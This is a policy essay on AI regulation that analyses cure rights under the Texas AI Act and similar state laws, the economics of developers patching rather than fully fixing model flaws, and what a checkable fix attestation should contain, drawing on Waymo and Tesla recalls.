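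California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must describe the incident but need not describe a fix. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with no right to cure. A false claim to have fixed a dangerous capability could therefore cost a developer far more in California than a breached cure statement does in Texas. The law would not cover most flaws that ordinary users meet, such as bad medical advice.

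New York's RAISE Act, which covers similar developers, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's, at 72 hours, and a higher maximum penalty, at $3 million for repeat violations. As in California, the main duty is to report the incident, so a regulator that wants evidence of a fix will probably have to ask for it.

In 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which it had already delayed, with a narrower one on automated decisions that is due to take effect in January 2027. The 2024 law would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a high-risk system had caused discrimination, or probably had. It would also have given a defense to companies that discovered a violation through testing or feedback, but only if they cured it, which the Texas defense does not require. Colorado officials should rely on the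 new law's text for its terms on notice and cure, since many published summaries still describe the old one.

The federal government could still override some of these state laws. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Act in June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and Abbott told state agencies to protect their federal funding if it passed. A few days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, and Congress has not enacted a replacement. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Driscoll argues that Texas is less exposed than Colorado or California because its law prohibits certain conduct without prescribing how companies must test or alter their models. If so, the Texas Act may be one of the state laws most likely to survive, even though it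 requires the least of a developer's attestation.

### The dispute over cure rights

Supporters of cure rights can point to the privacy record. A company that can avoid a penalty by correcting a violation has a reason to do so within weeks, while a lawsuit could leave the public exposed for years. Cure notices also let a small enforcement office deal with dozens of companies. Small firms that did not know about a new law benefit most. The Texas Act covers anyone who deploys an AI system in the state, including, as Driscoll notes, a law firm that uses AI to review documents. Such a firm cannot retrain the model it rents, and it may need time to change its settings or find another supplier.

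A law can, however, spare small firms without giving the largest developers the same right to cure. The Texas draft exempted small businesses altogether. The final Act covers them but gives everyone the same 60 days to cure.

Critics object that a cure right lets a developer profit from an unlawful product until the attorney general notices, then correct it and pay nothing. EPA's Audit Policy avoids much of this problem by generally making firms repay what they gained and by refusing leniency once the government has found the violation. In Texas, the cure right begins only after the attorney general has found the violation, so it does little to reward companies for coming forward. The defense for violations that companies discover themselves rewards them for looking but not for reporting what they find.

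Some evidence suggests that companies wait for a warning before complying. In April 2025, more than a year after Connecticut's privacy law took effect, officials were still finding privacy notices that companies had not updated for years. Those companies may have been counting on a warning, or they may not have known about the law. Comparing compliance before and after the cure periods expired would help separate the two explanations, but the states' enforcement reports do not include that comparison.

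Expiry dates for cure periods are a reasonable compromise because they give companies time to learn a new law without indefinitely letting them avoid penalties by fixing violations. Connecticut still lets its attorney general offer a chance to cure, after considering factors such as the company's size, the number of violations and the likelihood of harm to the public. The attorney general can give a small shop time to repair a broken web form and refuse the same offer to a large company that has put children at risk, whereas the Texas AI Act would give both 60 days.

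## Why a developer may fix too little

A developer that receives a cure notice must decide how much to spend on fixing the flaw. Retraining a model and testing the result might cost millions of dollars, while adding an instruction or a filter costs very little and might satisfy a regulator who never retests the product. An official can estimate how tempting the cheaper change is by comparing the money it saves with what the developer would lose if someone exposed the inadequate fix.

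### When a patch is cheaper than a fix

Call the cost of a full fix F. It includes engineers' time, testing, and any sales the developer loses because the repaired product is slower or less useful. A patch, meaning a cheaper change that leaves much of the flaw in place, costs P. If someone exposes the patch, which happens with probability q, the developer pays a penalty L and has to make the full fix after all. The expected cost of patching is therefore P + q(L + F), and under-fixing pays when

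P + q(L + F) < F, or equivalently q < (F − P) / (L + F).

The fraction on the right is the chance of exposure that a regulator needs to make patching unprofitable. This is a variation on the standard economic model of compliance. Heyes (2000) explains in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* that firms in that model treat fines as a cost of doing business. A firm complies only if compliance costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

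Suppose a flaw violates the Texas AI Act, and a full fix costs $2 million while a patch costs $50,000. The flaw continues for 180 days after the developer tells the attorney general that it has cured the violation. The costs are hypothetical, but the penalties come from the Act.

| Penalty the court applies | Total penalty (L) | Chance of exposure needed to deter the patch |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 a day, the most for a continuing violation | $7.2 million | 21% |
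| $2,000 a day, the least for a continuing violation | $360,000 | 83% |
| $12,000, the most for one breach of the written statement | $12,000 | 97% |

To deter bad patches, the regulator has to expose about one in five at the highest daily penalty and five in six at the lowest. The $12,000 penalty for a breached statement hardly matters on its own. Even with no penalty, a developer that expected exposure would skip the patch, because it would waste $50,000 and still have to pay for the fix. Deterring the patch would then take a 97.5% chance of exposure, and the $12,000 penalty lowers that only to 96.9%.

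Nobody has measured how often outsiders expose bad AI patches. As a rough comparison, *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds committed by large public companies are detected. A driverless car passing a school bus is much easier to notice than accounting fraud, but bad advice in a private conversation may be harder. If outsiders exposed one in three bad AI patches, only the top daily penalty in the table would deter developers from making them.

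An official can also solve the formula for L, the penalty required at a given chance of exposure. L has to exceed about $3.9 million if the chance is one in three, and $17.5 million if it is one in ten.

### What the comparison leaves out

The Act does not specify how to count violations, and the needed chance of exposure depends heavily on the count. It would fall to 16% if a court counted 1,000 harmful conversations separately, because the minimum penalty would then be $10 million, but would be back near 97% if the court counted them as one violation.

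A developer that is exposed can also lose customers, investors and staff. The Texas Legislature barred private lawsuits under the AI Act but let the state recover its legal fees and investigation costs. People injured by a product may still be able to sue under other laws. These losses may be far larger than any penalty in the table when a flaw could kill someone. But if a flaw does a little harm to a great many people, few are likely to sue, and the statutory penalty may be most of what the developer stands to lose.

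Other omissions make patching more attractive. A firm cannot pay a penalty larger than its assets, and Heyes describes evidence that some large US companies have put their most environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with little money. An AI developer may also replace the model before anyone exposes the patch, and so never pay for the full fix. In the example, the patch would then be cheaper at the lowest daily penalty even if exposure were certain, because the $50,000 patch and $360,000 in penalties total $410,000, while the full fix costs $2 million.

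The comparison also assumes that the developer cares only about money. Heyes points out that most economic models of reporting assume a "rational liar," although the evidence suggests that some firms report honestly even when enforcement gives them no reason to. Many AI developers would presumably fix a dangerous flaw properly whatever the chance of exposure, but the official usually can't tell from an attestation whether a developer is one of them.

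### Why economists like self-reporting

Economists have generally favored letting firms report their own violations. The standard argument comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). Suppose a regulator has a 10% chance of detecting a violation and fines those it catches $1 million, so a violator pays $100,000 on average. If the regulator also lets firms confess and pay $100,000, violating is no cheaper than before. But the regulator no longer has to search for the firms that confess, and firms that dislike risk can trade a small chance of a large fine for a certain, smaller one.

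A 1993 paper by Malik used a more realistic model, in which inspections are sometimes wrong and imposing a penalty costs the regulator money. According to Heyes, Malik found that self-reporting lets the regulator inspect firms less often but requires it to punish them more often, presumably because firms that confess still have to pay something. If penalties are expensive to impose and inspections are cheap, the regulator may therefore do better by inspecting than by relying on self-reporting.

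Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added cleanup to the analysis of self-reporting. A firm that conceals a chemical leak cleans it up only if the authorities catch it, whereas in Innes's model a firm that reports the leak always cleans up as much as the benefits justify the cost. The government can also threaten firms that don't report with stiffer penalties at no extra cost, so it needs less enforcement to deter the same number of violations. This is a strong argument for encouraging developers to report flaws, because an unreported flaw may go on harming people indefinitely.

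Kaplow and Shavell's argument for having firms report their own violations is a much weaker argument for believing a developer that reports a flaw is gone. A firm seldom gains by confessing to a violation it did not commit, so a regulator can usually believe a confession. But a developer benefits from attesting to a fix whether or not the flaw is gone. The savings Kaplow and Shavell describe come from not having to search for violations that firms have already admitted. A regulator that tries to save more by not checking the repairs lowers q, the chance of exposing a patch, and so makes patching more profitable.

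Some theoretical work on environmental audits leaves out partial fixes. In the model in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), a firm either fixes a problem, leaving no harm behind, or does not fix it. This simplification is reasonable for studying whether firms look for violations, which was the paper's subject, but partial fixes are common in AI.

### Penalties that discourage looking

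The complaint behind the audit privilege laws was that a firm's own investigation can help a regulator punish it. Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that when this is true, the usual penalties give firms too little reason to investigate, even if the penalties are set at exactly the right level to make firms fix what they find.

In one of their examples, a regulator has a 30% chance of detecting a violation if the firm has investigated it and a 15% chance if the firm has not. Suppose the violation does $1 million of harm and costs $700,000 to fix. For a firm that has investigated to pay for the full harm on average, the regulator must set the fine at about $3.3 million, because 30% of that is $1 million. That firm then prefers to fix the violation. But a firm that has not investigated expects to pay only 15% of the fine, or about $500,000. This is less than the $700,000 fix, even before the cost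 of investigating, so the firm saves money by not investigating.

AI developers face the same choice when deciding how widely to look for failures related to the one in a complaint. A company told that its chatbot misreads liver tests may well suspect that it also misreads kidney tests. If engineers check and find that it does, the company has another flaw to fix and a written record that it knew. If they check only the liver questions, the company can truthfully report that it has no evidence of further problems. A lawyer's advice to keep the investigation "focused" is enough to produce this result, even if nobody decides to hide anything.

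Pfaff and Sanchirico's ideal solution is to fine a firm more if it did not look. In the example, that fine would be about $6.7 million, so the firm would expect to pay $1 million whether it looked or not. Because a regulator often can't see how hard a firm looked, they suggested three kinds of indirect evidence:

- **How the regulator found the violation.** If internal documents led the regulator to it, the firm probably investigated, and the fine should be lower. In their example, the fine is eight times the harm without such documents and one and a third times with them. (The paper describes the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its sums balance only at one and a third.)
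- **Whether the firm disclosed it.** A firm has to investigate before it can disclose. But Pfaff and Sanchirico warned that firms may disclose their milder violations to distract the regulator from serious ones.
- **Whether the firm would have fixed it.** If a violation was cheap to fix relative to the likely penalty, a firm that left it alone probably did not know about it. The regulator adds an extra fine for that ignorance.

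The extra fine for ignorance, which they called "inverse negligence," would suit AI best. Suppose a developer attests that it has fixed its model's answers about the liver, and the regulator then finds the same mistakes in those about the kidney. If a day of testing would have revealed these mistakes and the same retraining would have removed them, the developer should pay more for not looking. An official would need only a rough idea of what the testing and the fix would have cost. Adjusting fines by how the regulator found the flaw would be harder, because it requires figures on how often developers' documents reveal flaws, and no AI regulator has them.

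Under all of Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposals, a firm that investigates itself still faces a fine high enough to make fixing a serious violation cheaper than leaving it unfixed. The Texas defense for violations that a company discovers itself has no such safeguard.

### Under-fixing without bad faith

A deadline may also lead a developer to fix too little, even if the developer never compares penalties. OpenAI needed months to trace its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a training reward, and Texas allows 60 days for a cure. A developer that needs 90 days to find a cause and retrain its model cannot offer a full fix by day 60. It can either call a patch a cure or admit that the work is unfinished and lose its protection from a lawsuit. Developers would answer more honestly if the law let them report a patch as interim and give a date for the full fix. OSHA can similarly ask for a plan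 when a workplace hazard will take more than 90 days to correct.

A full fix can also make the product worse. The medical chatbot described earlier has 50,000 relevant conversations a week and gives dangerous advice in 1,000 of them. A strict filter that stops 95% of the dangerous answers but also blocks 5% of the good ones would leave 50 dangerous conversations a week and withhold 2,450 good answers. A looser filter that stops 60% of the dangerous answers and blocks 1% of the good ones would leave 400 dangerous conversations and withhold 490 good answers. Some of the people the strict filter turns away may need help urgently, so an engineer could choose the looser one in good conscience. But the developer loses customers when its chatbot refuses to answer, while users bear most of the harm from bad advice, so the developer will tend to choose a looser filter than the public would want.

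The way companies organize repairs can have the same effect. Software teams usually record each fault as a "ticket" and close it when the work is done. The ticket often describes the example in the complaint. If managers judge engineers by how many tickets they close, an engineer who blocks three reported questions in an afternoon looks more productive than one who spends a month finding out why the model answered them badly. A compliance officer may then see a closed ticket and sincerely attest that the flaw is fixed. The airlines that checked whether they had made a promised change, but not whether it worked, made a similar mistake.

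Higher penalties would do little about these causes unless managers responded by changing deadlines, targets or testing, because an engineer who doesn't know about the Texas Act won't fix more when its fines rise.

### The trouble with harsh penalties and light ones

For developers that do compare costs, a higher penalty makes patching less attractive, but it also makes honesty more expensive. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which this can leave more violations uncorrected. Each firm has a machine that reduces its pollution, and the machine sometimes gets unplugged, by accident or on purpose. A firm that reports this has to pay to plug the machine back in. If the fine for an unplugged machine is too high, firms stop reporting and more machines stay unplugged. Heyes also points out that if the coast guard punishes oil spills too heavily, tanker captains may not report them,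 and the cleanup starts later.

After a developer receives a cure notice, the regulator already knows about the original flaw, but the developer can still hide that its fix failed. Suppose it attests to a cure in good faith on day 58, and its own monitoring shows in week ten that the flaw has returned. If the penalty is the same whether the developer reports this or an outsider discovers it, the developer has good reason to keep quiet. It will report the failure only if the penalty for doing so is clearly lower than the penalty it would face if someone else found it.

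Harsh penalties can also lead firms to spend more on lawyers. Heyes describes models in which a firm can reduce what it pays either by polluting less or by contesting the penalty. In some of them, a tougher standard or a higher fine leads to more pollution. In one, by Nowell and Shogren, making legal waste disposal cheaper reliably reduces illegal dumping, while raising the fine may not. The AI equivalent would be to make a full fix cheaper. If more time or better tests cut its cost from $2 million to $1 million in the Texas example, the chance of exposure needed at the lowest daily penalty would fall from 83% to 70%.

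Light penalties have a different problem, because a firm that expects leniency may take more risks in the first place. Admati and colleagues modeled a company that profits from a harmful activity until the authorities detect it and fine the company. In one example, the chance of detection is 40% in each period. The authorities offer up to 40% off the fine if the company adopts a compliance program, which raises the chance to 60%. The company accepts, and the harmful activity lasts a third less time. But because the fine is lower, the company does nearly three times as much of it, and total harm rises by 22%.

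When the starting fine was half as large, the same discount instead reduced harm by 17%, because the company was already doing so much harm that ending it sooner mattered more. Requiring the program without offering a discount cut harm by 28% in both cases. The model fits a developer that knowingly releases a risky product better than one surprised by a flaw. Its results are still a reason to be wary of cure rights, which amount to a 100% discount for any violation that the developer corrects in time.

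US prosecutors have become more lenient. In May 2025, the Justice Department promised not to charge companies that report and remedy their own misconduct and cooperate fully. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan have since offered similar leniency even when whistleblowers or the press had already exposed the fraud, which would usually disqualify a firm under EPA's Audit Policy. Admati and colleagues call the case for such generous terms "highly questionable." Innes's model supports more leniency, since leniency is worth more when it brings prompt cleanup. The disagreement is largely about whether the cleanup is real and whether the promise of leniency encouraged the violation.

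It also matters whether a penalty grows with the violation. Economists call one version of this "marginal deterrence". Once a firm has decided to violate a rule, how far it goes depends on how fast the penalty rises, not on its overall level. A flat $12,000 fine for a breached statement is the same whether a developer removed 90% of dangerous answers or 10%. If the fine rose with the remaining failure rate, even a developer that had decided against a full fix would have a reason to make a better patch.

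### Watching developers whose fixes have failed

When the law caps penalties, a regulator can still discourage failed fixes by watching the developer more closely afterward. Harrington proposed a model of this in 1988 to explain why most firms seemed to comply with environmental rules most of the time although regulators rarely punished violations. According to Heyes, officials in Connecticut, for example, knew of about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, and those penalties averaged $221.

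In the simplest version of Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups by the result of their last inspection. A firm in the good group that breaks the rules pays nothing but moves to the bad group, where the next violation brings the maximum penalty. It can return by passing an inspection. Firms in the bad group therefore comply partly to avoid the fine and partly to regain lenient treatment. This can make firms comply even when fining every violation the maximum amount would not.

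Similarly, after one of a developer's fixes fails, an AI regulator could retest every fix the developer attests to for the next two years. Suppose this cost the developer $3 million in staff time and delayed releases. Adding that to the lowest daily penalty in the Texas example would reduce the needed chance of exposure from 83% to 36%, without changing the law. The regulator would have to apply the policy consistently, because developers will ignore a threat they have never seen it carry out.

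The best estimate of how much such a policy can achieve comes from Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), who modeled EPA's treatment of repeat air polluters. EPA imposes high fines on these polluters and designates some as high-priority violators. *Escalation of Scrutiny* estimates that pollution damage would rise by 164% if EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more severely but kept total fines the same. EPA has not tried this change, so the estimate relies on a model of how plants invest in pollution controls.

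Other work suggests a smaller or less certain effect. In a laboratory experiment that moved participants between two inspection groups, Cason and Gangadharan (2006, *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*) found that compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts. Raymond (1999, *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*) showed that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their compliance costs. AI regulators rarely know what a fix would cost. Even so, it makes sense to concentrate tests on developers whose fixes have failed, because firms with poor records were less likely to keep their promises in the environmental studies.

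### Four ways to penalize a failed fix

One proposal is to charge a lower penalty for an honest report of partial repair. The Texas Act undermines this. A developer that has removed 80% of dangerous answers may be unable to truthfully claim that it has cured the violation, and if it admits this, the attorney general can sue. If it claims a full cure, the case may end. Suppose a false claim has a 20% chance of being exposed and the penalty for a breached statement is $12,000. Lying then adds an average of only $2,400 to the developer's costs, so even a modest penalty for honesty would make lying cheaper. If the penalty for lying were $1 million, the average would be $200,000, and the regulator could charge $100,000 for an honest report while keeping honesty cheaper.

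Even a regulator that wants a complete fix can benefit from giving partial credit. In an example from Heyes, a firm must comply with two rules. Complying with each costs 15, and the maximum penalty for breaking each is 10, so the firm breaks both. If the regulator offers to overlook one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts, because complying with one rule costs 15 while the penalties for breaking both could total 20. But a firm that would have obeyed both rules may take the same deal and obey only one. An AI regulator could reduce that risk by setting a deadline for the rest of the fix and raising the charge if the developer misses it.

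A much higher penalty for knowingly false statements would complement the lower one for honesty. The higher penalty should not apply to a developer that tested its fix carefully and was wrong, or developers will be afraid to attest to anything. But if the penalty depends on knowledge, a developer can protect itself by not measuring the failure rate, as Pfaff and Sanchirico's firms do by not investigating. So the regulator would also need to penalize developers that attest to a fix without reasonably testing it.

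Requiring a named officer to certify a fix is meant to put that officer personally at risk if the claim is false. US law already requires chief executives of public companies to certify financial reports. *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) analyzes how penalties should be divided between a firm and its employees. A fine on the company works only if its owners can influence the staff whose decisions caused the violation. When they can't, penalizing individuals may work better. An officer who has to sign is also likely to ask the engineers what they tested, which could catch some honest mistakes, such as assuming a flaw is fixed because its ticket is closed.

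Admati and colleagues are skeptical of relying on individual penalties, because a company can offset them by giving the manager more shares, promising to cover any fine or buying insurance. Lawmakers could forbid a company to pay an officer's fine, but a larger salary would be harder to prevent. A company cannot take on an officer's prison sentence, but it can pay the officer more for accepting the risk. More simply, a company could get around certification by appointing an officer who knows very little about the model. To prevent this, the law could require the person who signs to have authority over the fix and to have seen the test results.

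The remaining proposal is to make relief from penalties provisional until someone has verified the fix, which raises the chance of exposure instead of the penalty. If the regulator retested every attested fix and its tests caught 90% of bad patches, even the lowest daily penalty in the Texas example would be enough, since it needs only an 83% chance of exposure. The $12,000 penalty alone would still be too small. If the regulator could retest only one fix in three, the chance of exposure from its own tests would fall to 30%, and the penalty would have to exceed $4.5 million.

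Provisional relief burdens developers that did the work properly, because their cases stay open until the regulator acts. A small company might struggle to raise money while it faces a possible penalty. A deadline for the retest would help, but if relief became final whenever the regulator missed the deadline, an understaffed office would soon be accepting attestations by default. A better rule would let a developer that has waited too long pay for a test by someone the regulator chooses. Under any of these rules, the developer has to commit in advance to a result that the retest could contradict, because almost no test could contradict a statement that it has "improved safety".

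## What the statement must contain and commit the developer to

A statement can be detailed and still make no claim that a test could disprove. In July 2026, Waymo told NHTSA that all 3,871 cars in a recall over freeway construction zones had received new software to "improve the recognition" of those zones. Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gave no failure rate from before or after the update and no performance level that the updated cars would meet.

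Waymo's cars then had eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). That month, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). None of this contradicts what Waymo wrote in July, because its cars may recognize construction zones better than they did in the spring and still drive into some. If Waymo had committed to, say, fewer than one such entry per million freeway miles, an official who knew its mileage could have checked whether it had met that commitment.

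### A vague attestation and a checkable one

The medical chatbot described earlier gave dangerous advice in 2 of every 100 relevant conversations. Suppose the company retrains it and writes to the regulator: "After isolated reports of inaccurate health answers, we promptly strengthened our chatbot's safeguards. Testing confirms that the issue is resolved." The table compares that letter with one the company could have written about the same work.

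| Item | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | "Isolated reports of inaccurate health answers" | The chatbot gives medical advice that could harm someone who followed it, in any language we offer |
| Versions and products | "Our chatbot" | Version 4.1 on our website, phone app and API, from March 3 to May 20 |
| Cause | Nothing | Probably a training reward that favored reassuring answers; we have not ruled out other causes |
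| Change | "Strengthened our chatbot's safeguards" | Deleted the reward and retrained the model as version 4.2, with no new filter or instruction |
| Acceptance criterion | Nothing | At most 5 dangerous answers per 1,000 test conversations, agreed with the regulator on April 28, before testing |
| Failure rates | "Testing confirms that the issue is resolved" | 103 failures in 5,000 test conversations for version 4.1, and 11 in the same 5,000 for version 4.2 |
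| New faults | Nothing | Version 4.2 refuses 4.5% of harmless medical questions, up from 3% |
| Remaining failures | Nothing | 7 of the 11 failures concerned children's drug doses |
| Responsible officer | "The Trust and Safety Team" | The head of model development, by name, who reviewed the results on May 18 |

The checkable letter makes the company look worse because it lists 11 failures and a rise in refusals. If confident wording reassures officials, companies will send them more letters like the vague one.

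### The flaw, the versions and the cause

A developer should describe the flaw as a kind of behavior, so that blocking only the reported examples doesn't count as a fix. Waymo did this well in May 2026, after one of its empty cars had detected flooding on a 40 mph road and driven on at reduced speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect in general terms, saying that a car may slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, and it recalled 3,791 vehicles. A tester could check for that behavior on any such road.

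Even a general description of the flaw can be too narrow. Waymo's summer recall concerned freeway construction zones, but its November recall concerns closed freeway lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Police can close a lane without construction, so Waymo could argue that at least some of the later incidents involved a different flaw. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), whose permit Waymo needs, regarded the construction-zone entries as a recurrence. The regulator should write or at least approve the description, because the wording determines which later incidents count against the fix.

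The statement should list the versions and products it covers, so that a developer can't fix the flaw in one place and leave it in another, as X did when it restricted Grok's public posts but not Grok's own website. For a chatbot, the list should include the API and any older versions that business customers still use. NHTSA asked Tesla for the software version on every car and the date each car installed the remedy, which would let investigators separate crashes before the fix from those after it. The developer should also have to update the list. Waymo's summer recall covered only its fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall covers 4,488 vehicles across the fifth and sixth generations.

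The developer should state the cause of the flaw and how sure it is of that cause, or officials may mistake a guess for a finding. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes. Its cars were back on freeways by the time it amended its filing in July, but it left the field for the cause blank. Elsewhere in the filing, it attributed the behavior to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. Those problems need different repairs. If a car sees the cones and drives between them to avoid a stopped truck, better recognition of cones will not help. Waymo's update addressed both possibilities, which was sensible if it did not know which mattered more, but an official could not tell from the filing whether it knew.

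A developer that has not found the cause should be able to admit that without penalty. The official can ask for a longer period of monitoring in return.

### The change and the evidence that it worked

"Strengthened safeguards" could mean a retrained model or one extra sentence of instructions, so the developer should list each change separately and explain how it addresses the flaw. Waymo's freeway remedy combined new software, staff procedures for identifying planned closures, and more help from remote assistants. If the remedy depended mainly on the staff procedures, it could weaken when the company was short of staff, even if the software had not changed.

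NHTSA's letter to Tesla of May 6, 2024, is a good model for questions about a change. The agency asked how each of the five parts of the Autopilot remedy addressed the defect, why Tesla had designed it that way, and what tests of it Tesla had run or planned. It also asked why Tesla let owners go back to switching Autopilot on with two pulls, and why it didn't make the single pull the default. Questions about rejected options are especially useful for detecting fixes that do too little, because a developer that chose a cheaper change must explain why. NHTSA also demanded the internal documents, including drafts, that could contradict Tesla's reasons.

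The agency asked Tesla why it had left related updates out of the recall, how it had found each problem, how much it had expected each update to reduce crashes, and how much each update actually had. If regulators don't ask such questions, a developer can attest to a narrow fix while repairing the rest of the flaw without telling them, or leaving it unrepaired.

Tesla had eight weeks to answer NHTSA's questions. An incomplete answer could cost it up to $27,168 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $136 million, whereas a breached cure statement in Texas costs at most $12,000. But NHTSA sent the questions almost five months after Tesla filed the recall, so an AI regulator should require answers to such questions in the original attestation.

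An acceptance criterion is the maximum failure rate allowed after a fix and the conditions for testing it. The developer and the regulator should agree on it before testing begins. Otherwise the chatbot company could measure 7 dangerous answers per 1,000 conversations and then announce that its target had been 10. The conditions should specify the languages, the length of the conversations, and who decides what counts as dangerous. NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had calculated a predicted effectiveness for each part of its remedy and, if so, how. Such a prediction is much more useful if the company makes it before release than after seeing the crash reports.

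The developer must also run the same test on the old and new versions. Suppose it tested version 4.1 on its hardest questions and found 2% failures, then tested version 4.2 on everyday questions and found 0.2%. Version 4.1 might also have failed only 0.2% of the everyday questions, in which case retraining achieved nothing. NHTSA wanted a similar comparison for cars on the road, so it asked Tesla for weekly counts of warnings telling drivers to put their hands on the wheel, in cars with and without the remedy.

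A developer can reduce almost any failure rate by making the product do less, so the statement should list new faults. In the example, the rise in refusals means about 750 more unanswered questions a week. Waymo's freeway update carried a less obvious risk. Waymo had concluded that its cars might be giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, so it changed the software to give construction zones more priority. That change could make the cars worse at avoiding the other hazards, but Waymo reported no results for those hazards.

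The list of remaining failures can show that the fix did not work for a particular group of users, which a good average can hide. If 250 of the 5,000 test conversations were about children's drug doses, the 7 failures there are a 2.8% failure rate, higher than the chatbot's overall rate before the fix. The company might reasonably stop the chatbot from answering those questions until it can do better.

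If the statement names an officer who controls the fix and has seen the results, the company cannot later blame a misunderstanding between its lawyers and engineers. NHTSA also required Tesla to give the source of each answer and the date it last gathered the information. A compliance team that must do this cannot easily present test results from April as evidence about a model from June.

### What the developer should promise

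The company should keep version 4.1, along with its instructions, filters and settings, until the case closes for good, because nobody can repeat the comparison with version 4.2 without it. The public does not need access to it. The company should also agree in advance to retests of both versions, including when testers get access and what they may ask. If it can decide these terms later, it can delay until the result no longer matters.

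The developer should report later changes that could affect the fix. NHTSA asked Tesla for every change since July 2023 that might affect drivers' attention or how the system detects and responds to objects, with the version numbers before and after. It also asked about changes Tesla might release in the next 120 days. Advance notice is more useful because the regulator can test a change before it reaches the public. But a chatbot company may change its product several times a week, too often for an official to read a report on every change. The company could instead rerun the acceptance test whenever it changes the model, the standing instructions or the filters, and report the result.

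The developer should also commit to sharing data from real use for a set period. After a recall, a manufacturer owes NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, which takes about five years. Those reports mostly track how many vehicles have received the remedy, which is less useful when software can be updated quickly. Waymo finished its freeway update in two weeks. An AI regulator would learn more from the number of relevant conversations each quarter and the failure rate in a random sample of them. If it received only complaints, it could not tell whether they fell because the chatbot was safer or because fewer people used it.

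Finally, the developer should accept a list of events that will reopen the case. For the medical chatbot, the list might be:

- A retest finds more than 5 dangerous answers per 1,000 conversations.
- The rate in the quarterly sample rises above the same limit.
- Someone suffers serious harm after following advice of the kind described.
- The company misses a report, or changes the model without rerunning the test.

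NHTSA had no such list in the Waymo school bus case. Its original investigation was still open after the update, so it could already demand records, but it did not formally question the remedy until almost a year after Waymo reported it finished. A threshold of three violations by updated cars would apparently have reopened the matter by mid-January, based on what the Austin cameras recorded.

### Provisional closure

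These commitments allow a regulator to close a case provisionally, which means it stops pursuing a penalty but keeps the right to resume if a retest fails or one of the listed events occurs. The closure becomes final once the fix has passed its retest and the period for sharing data has ended without such an event. Reopening a case would mean only that the regulator no longer accepts the attestation as sufficient, not that the developer lied.

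NHTSA's handling of the flooded-road recall has some of these features. In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency acknowledged Waymo's temporary limits on driving but wrote "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report, so anyone who opens the file can see that the case is unfinished.

California's DMV went further in November and banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban will remain until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, so Waymo cannot return just by announcing another update. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has given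 no timeline. "Reliably" needs a number, because without one Waymo cannot know what it has to show, and the DMV could accept weak evidence or reject strong evidence.

The Texas AI Act requires very little of this. The attorney general could list the nine items and the commitments in the notice of violation, so a developer knows what would persuade the office that a cure is real. A developer could refuse to provide them, but its refusal would help the office decide which cures to investigate.

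### When the honest answer is "not yet fixed"

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, and each time the company responded by restricting freeway driving.

| When | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to recognize and respond to closures |
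| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 9 | Eleven closed-lane incidents | Stopped freeway rides nationwide after California's ban and filed a new recall, with no fix yet |

In the June version of *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo promised to update the report once it had deployed a remedy. NHTSA's reply, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), recorded the remedy as "currently under development" and noted the restriction on freeway driving. Officials therefore knew that the flaw remained, and road workers were safe from it because Waymo's driverless cars were not on the freeways. In the school bus case, by contrast, Waymo reported that its remedy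 was finished and kept its cars on the road, where they continued to pass buses.

The restriction protected people better than the remedy that replaced it. It was also much easier to verify, since anyone can see whether a driverless car is on a freeway, but an outsider cannot easily tell how well its software recognizes cones. Similarly, an official could confirm within minutes that a chatbot had stopped answering questions about children's drug doses, although a determined user might still get around the block.

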